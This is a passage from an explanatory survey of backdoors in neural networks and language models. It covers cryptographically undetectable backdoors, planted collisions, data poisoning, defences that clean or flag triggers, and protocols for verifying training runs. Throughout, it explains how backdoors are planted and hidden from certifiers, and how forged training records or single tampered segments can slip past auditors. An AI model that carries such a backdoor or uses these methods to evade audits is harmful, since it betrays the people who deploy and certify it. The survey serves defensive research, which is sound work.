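A more general result uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) consider developers who train a network by any method and then obfuscate it before release to protect their trade secrets. They prove that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in any such network and no efficient test can detect it, even with access to the weights. Unlike the trigger in the random-feature networks, the trigger for this backdoor can't be copied from examples.

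The proof only works if honest developers obfuscate their networks too. If they released ordinary weights, a certifier could reject any obfuscated model. Few developers would obfuscate a network this way at present, because the known methods are far too slow to be practical. A buyer worried about this attack can therefore refuse obfuscated models with little downside.

Kalavasis and colleagues also extend the result to language models. The original backdoor hides its signal in the least significant digits of the input, but text has no such digits, so they assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

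Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformer language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient attacker can make the model produce the payload without the secret, even with full access to the weights, but the construction is not fully undetectable to someone who can read them. A certifier might notice unusual structure in the model, but she could not find out what it does by searching for inputs, so the searches for triggers and payloads described earlier would all fail.

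### Collisions that honest models also contain

A certifier with unlimited computing power could defeat the backdoors in the previous constructions by trying every possible input or key. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one that even she could hardly detect. The network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, with *m* much smaller than *n*.
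- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink the difference between two inputs by very much. Developers can otherwise train them freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

Each of the *m* outputs of the first layer is a weighted sum of the *n* input values. Suppose the first three weights in one sum are 0.9, 0.4 and 1.3. Adding 1 to the first two values and subtracting 1 from the third leaves the sum unchanged. The dishonest trainer chooses a pattern of +1s and −1s covering all *n* values, then draws random weights on the condition that these changes almost cancel out in all *m* sums. Adding the pattern to any input then produces a second input that the network treats as almost identical to the first. Such a pair is called a collision.

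This gives the attacker less control than a payload would. They can make the network respond to an altered input as it did to the original, but they can't choose what it outputs. In a system that looks for matches, this could still cause false positives or false negatives.

Honest networks of this kind also contain collisions. Take a random first layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs. For any one pattern of +1s and −1s, the chance that a given sum has a magnitude below 0.2% of its typical size is about 0.16%. The chance that all 100 sums are this small is about 10<sup>−280</sup>. But there are 2<sup>1000</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, so on average about 10<sup>21</sup> of them make all 100 sums this small. In large networks, nobody can find such a pattern efficiently if the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

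The honest trainer draws a matrix that happens to have many working patterns, but never learns any of them. The dishonest trainer first picks a pattern and then draws a matrix in which it works. The two methods produce matrices with almost the same distribution. The only difference is that the second method favours matrices with more working patterns, and this bias is small because, as Bogdanov and colleagues prove, the number of working patterns varies little from one matrix to another.

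Whether a collision is "planted" therefore depends on what the trainer knows as well as on the weights. Even an honestly trained network of this kind contains collisions, so a certificate that it has none would be false. A useful certificate would state that nobody knows a collision, but no one can establish that from the weights. A trainer can prove knowledge of a pattern by revealing it, which Bogdanov and colleagues suggest as a way to prove who trained a model. An honest trainer can't prove ignorance by handing over the weights, and would instead have to show where the random numbers came from.

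The undetectability doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption. Such assumptions are needed only to show that other people can't find collisions themselves. But ε is larger here than in the cryptographic results. It is Õ(√(*m*/*n*)) (√(*m*/*n*) up to constant and logarithmic factors), so the guarantee is strong only when the first layer compresses the input greatly.

A very simple test comes close to this limit. The certifier squares all the weights in the first layer and adds them up. For an honest matrix, the total averages *mn*, with a standard deviation of √(2*mn*). For a backdoored one, the average is lower by about *m*. If the layer compresses a million inputs to 100, the difference is 100 and the standard deviation is about 14,000, so the test improves on guessing by only about 0.3 percentage points. (This is ε for that test, the difference between its two pass rates.)

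The same arithmetic gives a different result for the network that Bogdanov and colleagues built as a demonstration, which turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers so that similar items end up close together. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so the sum of squares should separate honest and backdoored versions by about 16 percentage points. The demonstration does show that a network can meet the three conditions and still be useful. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models on the same pictures.

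Bogdanov and colleagues also planted much stronger collisions than the theorem covers, in single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted pattern came hundreds of millions of times closer to cancelling out than the best pattern found by any of three search methods. A standard statistical test on the rows of one such matrix found nothing unusual. A matrix of that size generated without planting would almost certainly contain no collision nearly as strong, so an unlimited search could expose the planting. They think it plausible that no efficient test can expose it, but they have not proved this.

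None of this applies directly to a language model, because its first layer is trained. Even ordinary classifiers tend not to meet the second condition, because they usually compress a large internal layer into a short list of classes.

| Backdoor | Models covered | Tests that fail | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Any classifier | Efficient black-box tests | One-way functions exist |
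| Rigged random features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Efficient tests, even with weights and data | Lattice problems or sparse principal component analysis are hard |
| Obfuscated network | Any network, if honest developers obfuscate too | Efficient tests, even with weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Cryptographic transformer | Specially built language models | Efficient searches for a trigger, even with weights | Cryptographic hardness |
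| Planted collision | Fixed, compressing random first layer and two other conditions | All tests, apart from an advantage of Õ(√(*m*/*n*)) | None for undetectability |

### Checking each input instead of the model

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender.

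The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that answers yes or no to each input. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker next chooses a backdoored function that answers differently on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a small share *b* of inputs. (The paper calls this share ε, renamed here because it is unrelated to the certifier's ε.) Both functions must belong to a class agreed in advance. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

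The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender could not win. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could use functions that return yes on exactly one input and no on all others. She could choose an original function that returns yes on the trigger and a backdoored one that returns yes on some other random input. The defender would see a function with one randomly placed yes and an input on which it returns no, whichever function was given, and so could not tell the two apart.

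When the trigger is random and the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of answers. A class with a high VC dimension is very flexible, so its functions are hard to learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

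1 − (VC dimension × *b*), up to a constant factor on the product,

or one half if that is larger.

The defender wins by learning the original function from the suspect one. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in ten million. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on 100,000 random inputs. The chance that the backdoor changed any of these answers is at most 1%. If it changed none, a good learning method can use them to predict the answer to a fresh random input with an error rate of at most 1%. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions for the input she is checking, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's answer. With well-chosen sample sizes, the chance of failure can be as low as about one in 10,000, ignoring the constant factor.

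For a large neural network, this defense is mainly a theoretical possibility. The VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, so for each vote, a defender of a model with billions of parameters would need billions of examples and would have to train a comparable model on them.

Limits on computing power make the game harder for the defender to win. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defender can also protect it, but the reverse does not always hold. For example, when all inputs to a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer) are equally likely, a defender can check an input in about the time it takes to run the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree from examples.

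Christiano and colleagues prove that if programs can be obfuscated efficiently, no efficient defender can protect the class of all circuits of reasonable size against backdoors. Neural networks can imitate circuits, so under the same assumption no efficient method can work for every possible network. The networks that ordinary training produces may well be easier to defend, but the theorem doesn't settle whether they are.

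A defender who wins this game flags triggers while the model is running, but doesn't certify that the model has no backdoor. A long period without a flag may just mean that nobody has used the trigger yet. The theorem also assumes that the trigger is random. Someone who plants a backdoor in a coding assistant can instead choose a phrase that suits the attack, and the theorem then gives no guarantee.

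### Backdoors that enter through the labels

All the undetectable backdoors described so far require the attacker to control the weights or the randomness of training. The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison the data cannot create a trigger rule that works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the key holder can produce.

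Suppose the attacker's rule decides which inputs are triggers and affects the training data only through the labels, so that triggered examples are paired with the payload and others with normal answers. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many examples, labelled as triggered or not, can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the defender fails, but so does the attack, because training can't install the rule.

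Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. When learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

This is useful after an attack is discovered. A company that has collected enough triggered requests from its logs can train a filter to recognise new ones, which would be impossible if the trigger were a signature. It is of little use to a certifier who has never seen a trigger, because the theorem compares how hard a rule is to learn with how hard it is to install, and her difficulty is obtaining examples to learn from. Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", is about as easy to learn as a rule can be, since one or two examples would reveal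 it. Without an example, the certifier still faces 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> candidates.

Suppose an attacker used 250 triggered examples and one ordinary prompt in 10<sup>12</sup> happens to contain the trigger. The certifier would need to sample about 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> random prompts to collect 250 triggered examples of her own. If she has the training data, she already has the attacker's examples, but she doesn't know which ones they are, and identifying them is the same task as finding the poison.

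Kaneko acknowledges this limit, stating that access to the weights does not by itself provide representative triggers and that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting a backdoor. In one experiment, labels from an existing trigger-search method were good enough for rules of moderate complexity, though more examples were needed. A certifier could try the same, but she would need a search that works on her model, and the gradient-based searches that Hughes and colleagues tested all failed.

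The theorem also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker optimised using the secret rule. Some of the clean-label attacks described earlier work by optimising inputs, so the argument may not apply to them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The defender applies the same procedure to every model, and it does no harm if the model was clean. The paper compares this to people washing their hands without checking them for germs first.

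The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face with *n* hours but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time (0.85<sup>3</sup>). If the user repeats this 101 times with a new random *u* each time and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1%, even if the program always gets *x* + *y* wrong when given *x* and *y* directly.

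A backdoored model resembles this program because it is usually right but wrong on inputs that an attacker cares about. For example, a supplier might sell a tax authority a model that picks out fraudulent returns but secretly clears certain people. The model is accurate on average, which the authority can check with a random sample of returns whose true status it knows.

To get an answer for one return, the authority submits several random returns instead. Each looks ordinary on its own, but they are related so that their answers can be combined into an answer for the original return. The supplier can corrupt the answer for a chosen person, but can't corrupt many ordinary answers without lowering the model's average accuracy.

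Combining the answers requires some regularity in the true labels, the correct answers the model is supposed to predict. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for three cases. In two of them, the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, and the method cleans one answer at a time. In the third, the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, one dominated by a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree or a function that depends on only a few inputs. The method then produces an entire clean model. In all three cases, the defender needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about the suspect model that she can't check.

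The defender is guaranteed a result that has good average accuracy and is essentially the same as one from a clean model produced independently of the suspect one. When the result is an entire clean model, the two distributions of models are almost identical. In the linear and polynomial cases, the predictions differ by no more than a small amount. An individual answer may still be wrong, but the attacker can't have chosen the error. The certificate from partition-and-vote training similarly ties an output to what clean training would have given, but a buyer can apply the new method to a finished model.

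Randomised smoothing also combines several answers from a model, but it protects against less. Goldwasser and colleagues note in their original work that the defender must know roughly how large the trigger is, and that an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger one. Smoothing also fails if the attacker corrupts every answer near a chosen input, because all the noisy copies are near it too. In the tax example, the supplier could clear one person's return and every slight variation on it. The newer method avoids this by using the model's answers on returns far from the one in question.

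No such method can work for every task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that any such method must assume something about the data, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might work on real systems. To use it on a coding assistant, a defender would need a way to recover the right answer to one request from the answers to several unrelated ones. Addition makes this possible for numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face, but nobody has an equivalent rule for programs or prose.

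## Can verifying the training process replace inspecting the model?

An attacker needs control of the weights or of the randomness in training to plant an undetectable backdoor. A developer could rule out both by proving that a model's weights came from a stated dataset, training program and random seed. An auditor would then only have to judge the data and the program, which people can read, instead of searching the weights, though any poison already in the data would remain.

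The most direct way to prove how a model was trained is to repeat the whole training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all developers combined. The repeated run also would not match the original exactly, because hardware introduces small differences. Practical methods therefore repeat only parts of the training.

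### The steps of a protocol

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed checking the training between saved copies of a network against hashes of the data. The hashes must be cryptographic, which means that changing one letter of a file gives a completely different hash and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. Choi and colleagues developed the idea for language models:

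1. The trainer hashes every training document, then hashes all those results together with a 32-bit number of the trainer's choice.
2. The final hash is the random seed. A public generator turns it into the starting weights and the order of the documents.
3. During training, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the training between two checkpoints is a segment.
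4. The auditor receives the data, the program and the checkpoints. She recomputes the seed and confirms that the first checkpoint follows from it and that the last one is the finished model.
5. She picks some segments, re-runs each from its first checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The seed depends on every document, so the trainer can't choose a convenient starting point or reorder the data to reproduce the effect of poisoned data. The trainer can still try many of the roughly four billion 32-bit numbers and keep the one that gives the best result, but can't make the generator produce a particular set of weights.

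The auditor must pick the segments only after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) propose that the trainer publish one hash for each pass through the data. The hash comes from a Merkle tree, so the trainer can later reveal one checkpoint and prove that the hash covered it. A random number generated after the hash is published then determines which segments the auditor checks. If she reveals her choices gradually, a trainer who knows how many there are can cheat undetected after the last one.

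She also has to check that every segment starts with exactly the weights the previous one ended with. Otherwise a trainer could present segments from an honest run and deliver a different model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not yet require this check.

### How many segments must the auditor re-run?

Suppose a share *f* of the segments is false and the auditor re-runs *k* segments chosen at random. Each choice lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − *f*, so all *k* do with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If she recognises a false segment whenever she re-runs one,

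chance of catching the trainer ≥ 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The true chance is slightly higher because she never picks the same segment twice. For *f* = 10%, checking 29 segments gives her a 95% chance of detection, however long the training run is. The table shows how auditing a run of 10,000 segments changes when fewer of them are false.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance of detection with 29 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
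|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 29 |
| 100 | 25% | About 295 |
| 10 | 3% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 9,500 |

The arithmetic is the same as for sampling documents. Re-running a few segments works well against a trainer who skipped a tenth of the work to save money. But if the trainer altered only one segment, the auditor has to repeat 95% of the training to have a 95% chance of catching it. Using fewer, longer segments doesn't help, because the auditor would still have to repeat about the same share of the run.

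Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of small network with up to 500,000 parameters, re-running ten segments each time. When the trainer had fabricated half of the run, no forgery passed. When the trainer had fabricated a tenth, 31% to 49% passed, compared with the 35% the formula allows. Every run with poisoned labels failed, because the poison affected the whole run and the auditor re-ran each segment with the correct labels. But the researchers calculate that the same check would have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of catching a trainer who tampered with one segment, for instance to plant a backdoor.

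An attacker may need to poison only one segment of the training run. Choi and colleagues' main language model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, processed 491,520 tokens per training step, so the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used (about 420,000 tokens) would fit into one of its 18,000 steps. Poisoned documents concentrated in one step might work less well than documents scattered through the training data, especially if that step came early in training. An auditor could always re-run the last few segments, where the poison's effect would have the least time to fade, but an attacker who knew this would choose an earlier segment.

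Secretly added data also undermines any limit obtained by inspecting the corpus. If the trainer adds 250 poisoned documents during one segment, the limit is still correct for the committed corpus but no longer covers all the data the model learned from.

### A cheap test for every segment

Choi and colleagues reduce the need to re-run segments by giving the auditor a test she can apply to every one. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. The auditor takes 1% of the documents in each segment and measures how well the checkpoints before and after the segment predict them. If the advantage doesn't appear at the right checkpoint, she re-runs the segment.

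The pattern appeared in GPT-2 and in public Pythia models with 70 million to one billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The test adds about 1.3% to the compute needed for training, not counting any segments the auditor re-runs.

The test caught several kinds of forged record. One joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another. The model showed no memorization of the documents from before the join, and the weights jumped there. When the forger smoothed out the jump with artificial checkpoints, those checkpoints showed no sign of training on their supposed data. The test could also detect that a trainer had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's documents.

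The auditor can't use it to find data the trainer secretly added, because she doesn't have those documents to test. Added data showed up only as an unusually large change in the weights, which re-running the segment then confirmed. In the experiments, the added data made up 5% of a segment when it came from a different source (computer code) and 50% when it came from the same source. The 250 poisoned documents would make up less than 0.1% of a segment. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights.

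*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that attacks were tested one at a time, not in combination. This matters because a trainer who combines attacks by adding some documents and skipping others can keep the total change in the weights looking normal.

### Rounding errors and forged records

An auditor who re-runs a segment of training gets slightly different weights even if the segment was reported honestly. Computers round after every addition, so the order of addition affects the result, and different processors add in different orders. The auditor has to accept small differences, and a forger can try to keep the discrepancies in a false record small enough to be accepted too.

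*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the best-known early scheme, had this weakness. It was designed to settle who owns a model, on the theory that forging a training record would take at least as much computation as training honestly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could produce valid-looking records with much less. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that an auditor could block the practical version of that attack by saving checkpoints more often. Their own attacks worked across different settings and took even less computation.

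Fang and colleagues exploited both the tolerance for noise and the rule for choosing which steps to check. *Proof-of-Learning* checked the steps that changed the weights most, so an attacker could influence which steps the auditor checked. Random selection avoids that problem, but Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how networks learn.

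A backdoor attacker is also harder to deter than a thief, who gains nothing if forging the record takes more computation than training. The attacker may willingly use more computation than an honest trainer would. Choi and colleagues therefore aim for security against any attacker using a feasible amount of computation, though they don't claim to have proved that they achieve it.

The tolerance can be wide. Nguyen and colleagues measure the difference after a re-run as a share of how far the weights moved during the segment. For their image classifier, the limit on this difference ranged from 5% to 84%, depending on the auditor's calibration run. In one forged run, the auditor picked a segment in which the trainer had skipped the last 15 of 50 steps. The difference was 58% and the limit was 65%, so the segment passed.

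In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) take a more precise approach for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. They compare gradients, the numbers used to calculate how each weight should change, because later steps in the calculation can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They also look at the whole spread of differences, because a single total could hide a large change to a few weights. They used honest runs on ten graphics processors to estimate how much variation to expect.

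With fixed training settings, the method rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest segments. It caught skipped data, outdated updates, lower-precision arithmetic and tampered inputs. Su and colleagues also used knowledge of the limits to design an attack that stayed within them while trying to change chosen predictions. The attack never succeeded against their method, but it defeated *Proof-of-Learning* and the memorisation test by Choi and colleagues in at least one setting each.

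The check added 14.3% to the computation required for training. On a Qwen3 language model, saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of nearly 2,000. The alternative, forcing every machine to do the arithmetic exactly the same way, would remove the need for a tolerance. According to Su and colleagues, an existing system of that kind added almost five times as much computation as theirs and needed over 1,000 times as much storage.

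But their system still re-runs only a random selection of segments. To deter cheating, it relies on a deposit that the provider loses if a check fails, which has to exceed whatever the provider could gain by cheating. That is reasonable if the provider's motive is to save on electricity, but nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be to deter someone from planting a backdoor in a bank's coding assistant.

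### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof could let an auditor verify training without re-running any of it. It is a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, and the auditor can check it without seeing the private data used. A proof of a whole training run would cover every step, so the auditor would detect even a single altered segment.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that begins with such a proof, linking a committed dataset to committed weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on the data or the model. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that no training document contains a suspicious web address, without publishing the documents.

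The difficulty is that the proofs take a long time to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take about six months, and each step of a language model would probably take longer. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that a much faster system, zkDL, can prove an update to a network with ten million parameters in under a second, but the smallest model in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues was 60 times as large.

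Liang and colleagues handle larger models by instead having the trainer prove how well the finished weights perform on test texts. The trainer first commits to the weights, and the auditor then chooses the texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the proof in less than half a second.

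The proof shows that the trainer didn't swap the model or tailor it to the auditor's texts. It doesn't cover the training itself, despite the phrase "proof of training" in the title. As with random prompts, a backdoored model would pass as long as the auditor's texts didn't contain the trigger.

### Data that changes after inspection

All of these protocols start from a fixed dataset, but some web datasets are only lists of addresses, and each developer downloads the pages or images again. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, by Carlini and colleagues (2023), examines how this content can change between inspection and use. The owner of an address can replace a harmless picture with a poisoned one after the inspector has seen it. If the owner lets a domain name lapse, an attacker can buy it and take over everything listed under it.

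Hashes close this gap if whoever compiles the list publishes one for each item. A developer can then discard any download that doesn't match. Harmless changes, such as a resized image or a corrected spelling, also produce a mismatch, so the developer loses some good data. A matching hash shows only that the item hasn't changed since the compiler recorded it, so it offers no protection if the attacker poisoned the page before then.

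For a certificate based on sampling, the developer should download and clean the data, then commit to the exact training files before the inspector draws her sample. If she samples the public list of addresses instead, her limit applies only to what those addresses contained on the day she looked.

### What a signature on a model proves

Publishers can protect finished weights in a similar way, by publishing a digitally signed hash of the model file. Anyone who downloads the file can then confirm who released it and that nobody has changed it since. The signature protects against tampering on a download site, but not against a backdoor the publisher put in the file before signing it.

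*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a backdoor planted in Phi-2, a language model with 2.78 billion parameters. Changing about 0.0002% of them, or roughly 5,600, was enough to make the model produce a chosen short string in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Eight prompts are few, but the experiment shows how small a backdoor edit can be. If a dishonest publisher signed the edited model, the signature would still be valid.

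A signature is still useful to a certifier because it ties her certificate to one exact file. Without that, a supplier could show her one model and deliver another.

### Testing a provider in secret

A customer who pays for training may have no access to checkpoints. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) suggest that a consumer protection authority could pose as an ordinary customer, give the provider a clean dataset and exact training instructions, and then examine the model it gets back.

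The attacker in this study plants backdoors by adding natural images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of fruit and vegetables, and labeling them all as horses. The images have no patch or other added pattern. The trained model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but also classifies fruit as horses.

Because the authority knows the data and instructions, it can train its own models for comparison. In most experiments, it trained 14 clean models and 14 with various backdoors. It then measured how much the provider's answers differed from the clean models' answers, and used the backdoored models to decide how large a difference is suspicious. Berta and colleagues report the result as Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for guessing.

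| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), ordinary training | 0.86 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 1.00 |
| Various backdoors, some built to evade the test, 28 comparison models | 0.68 |
| The same, 180 comparison models | 0.72 |

Training on images altered to fool the model (adversarial training) made backdoors easier to detect, so the authority should ask for it. A score of 1.00 means the test classified all 28 models correctly, but the true score could be as low as 0.80. Existing detectors did much worse on these backdoors. One that searches for small trigger patches scored between −0.07 and 0.36 on the CIFAR-10 models.

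The last two rows include providers who know the method and train the backdoored model to imitate a clean one. A score of 0.72 means 43 correct verdicts out of 50. Berta and colleagues warn that someone may invent a better way to evade the test.

Preparing the test takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, but the authority can reuse it as long as the task stays secret. The method only works when the authority supplies the data. It can't check a commercial language model trained on a private corpus, because nobody outside the company could train clean models for comparison.

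A clean result also applies only to the model that the authority bought. A provider who backdoors the models of 1 in 100 customers will probably deliver a clean one to the authority. Even with a perfect detector, the authority would need to make 299 secret purchases for a 95% chance of receiving at least one backdoored model. A provider who picks victims by name might never send the authority a backdoored model.

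### What official texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison the training data or the pretrained components used in training. It doesn't prescribe hashes, replay or any other method, or limit how much poison may remain. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary guidance. It gives developers and auditors common names for attacks and defences, but no test that a model has to pass.
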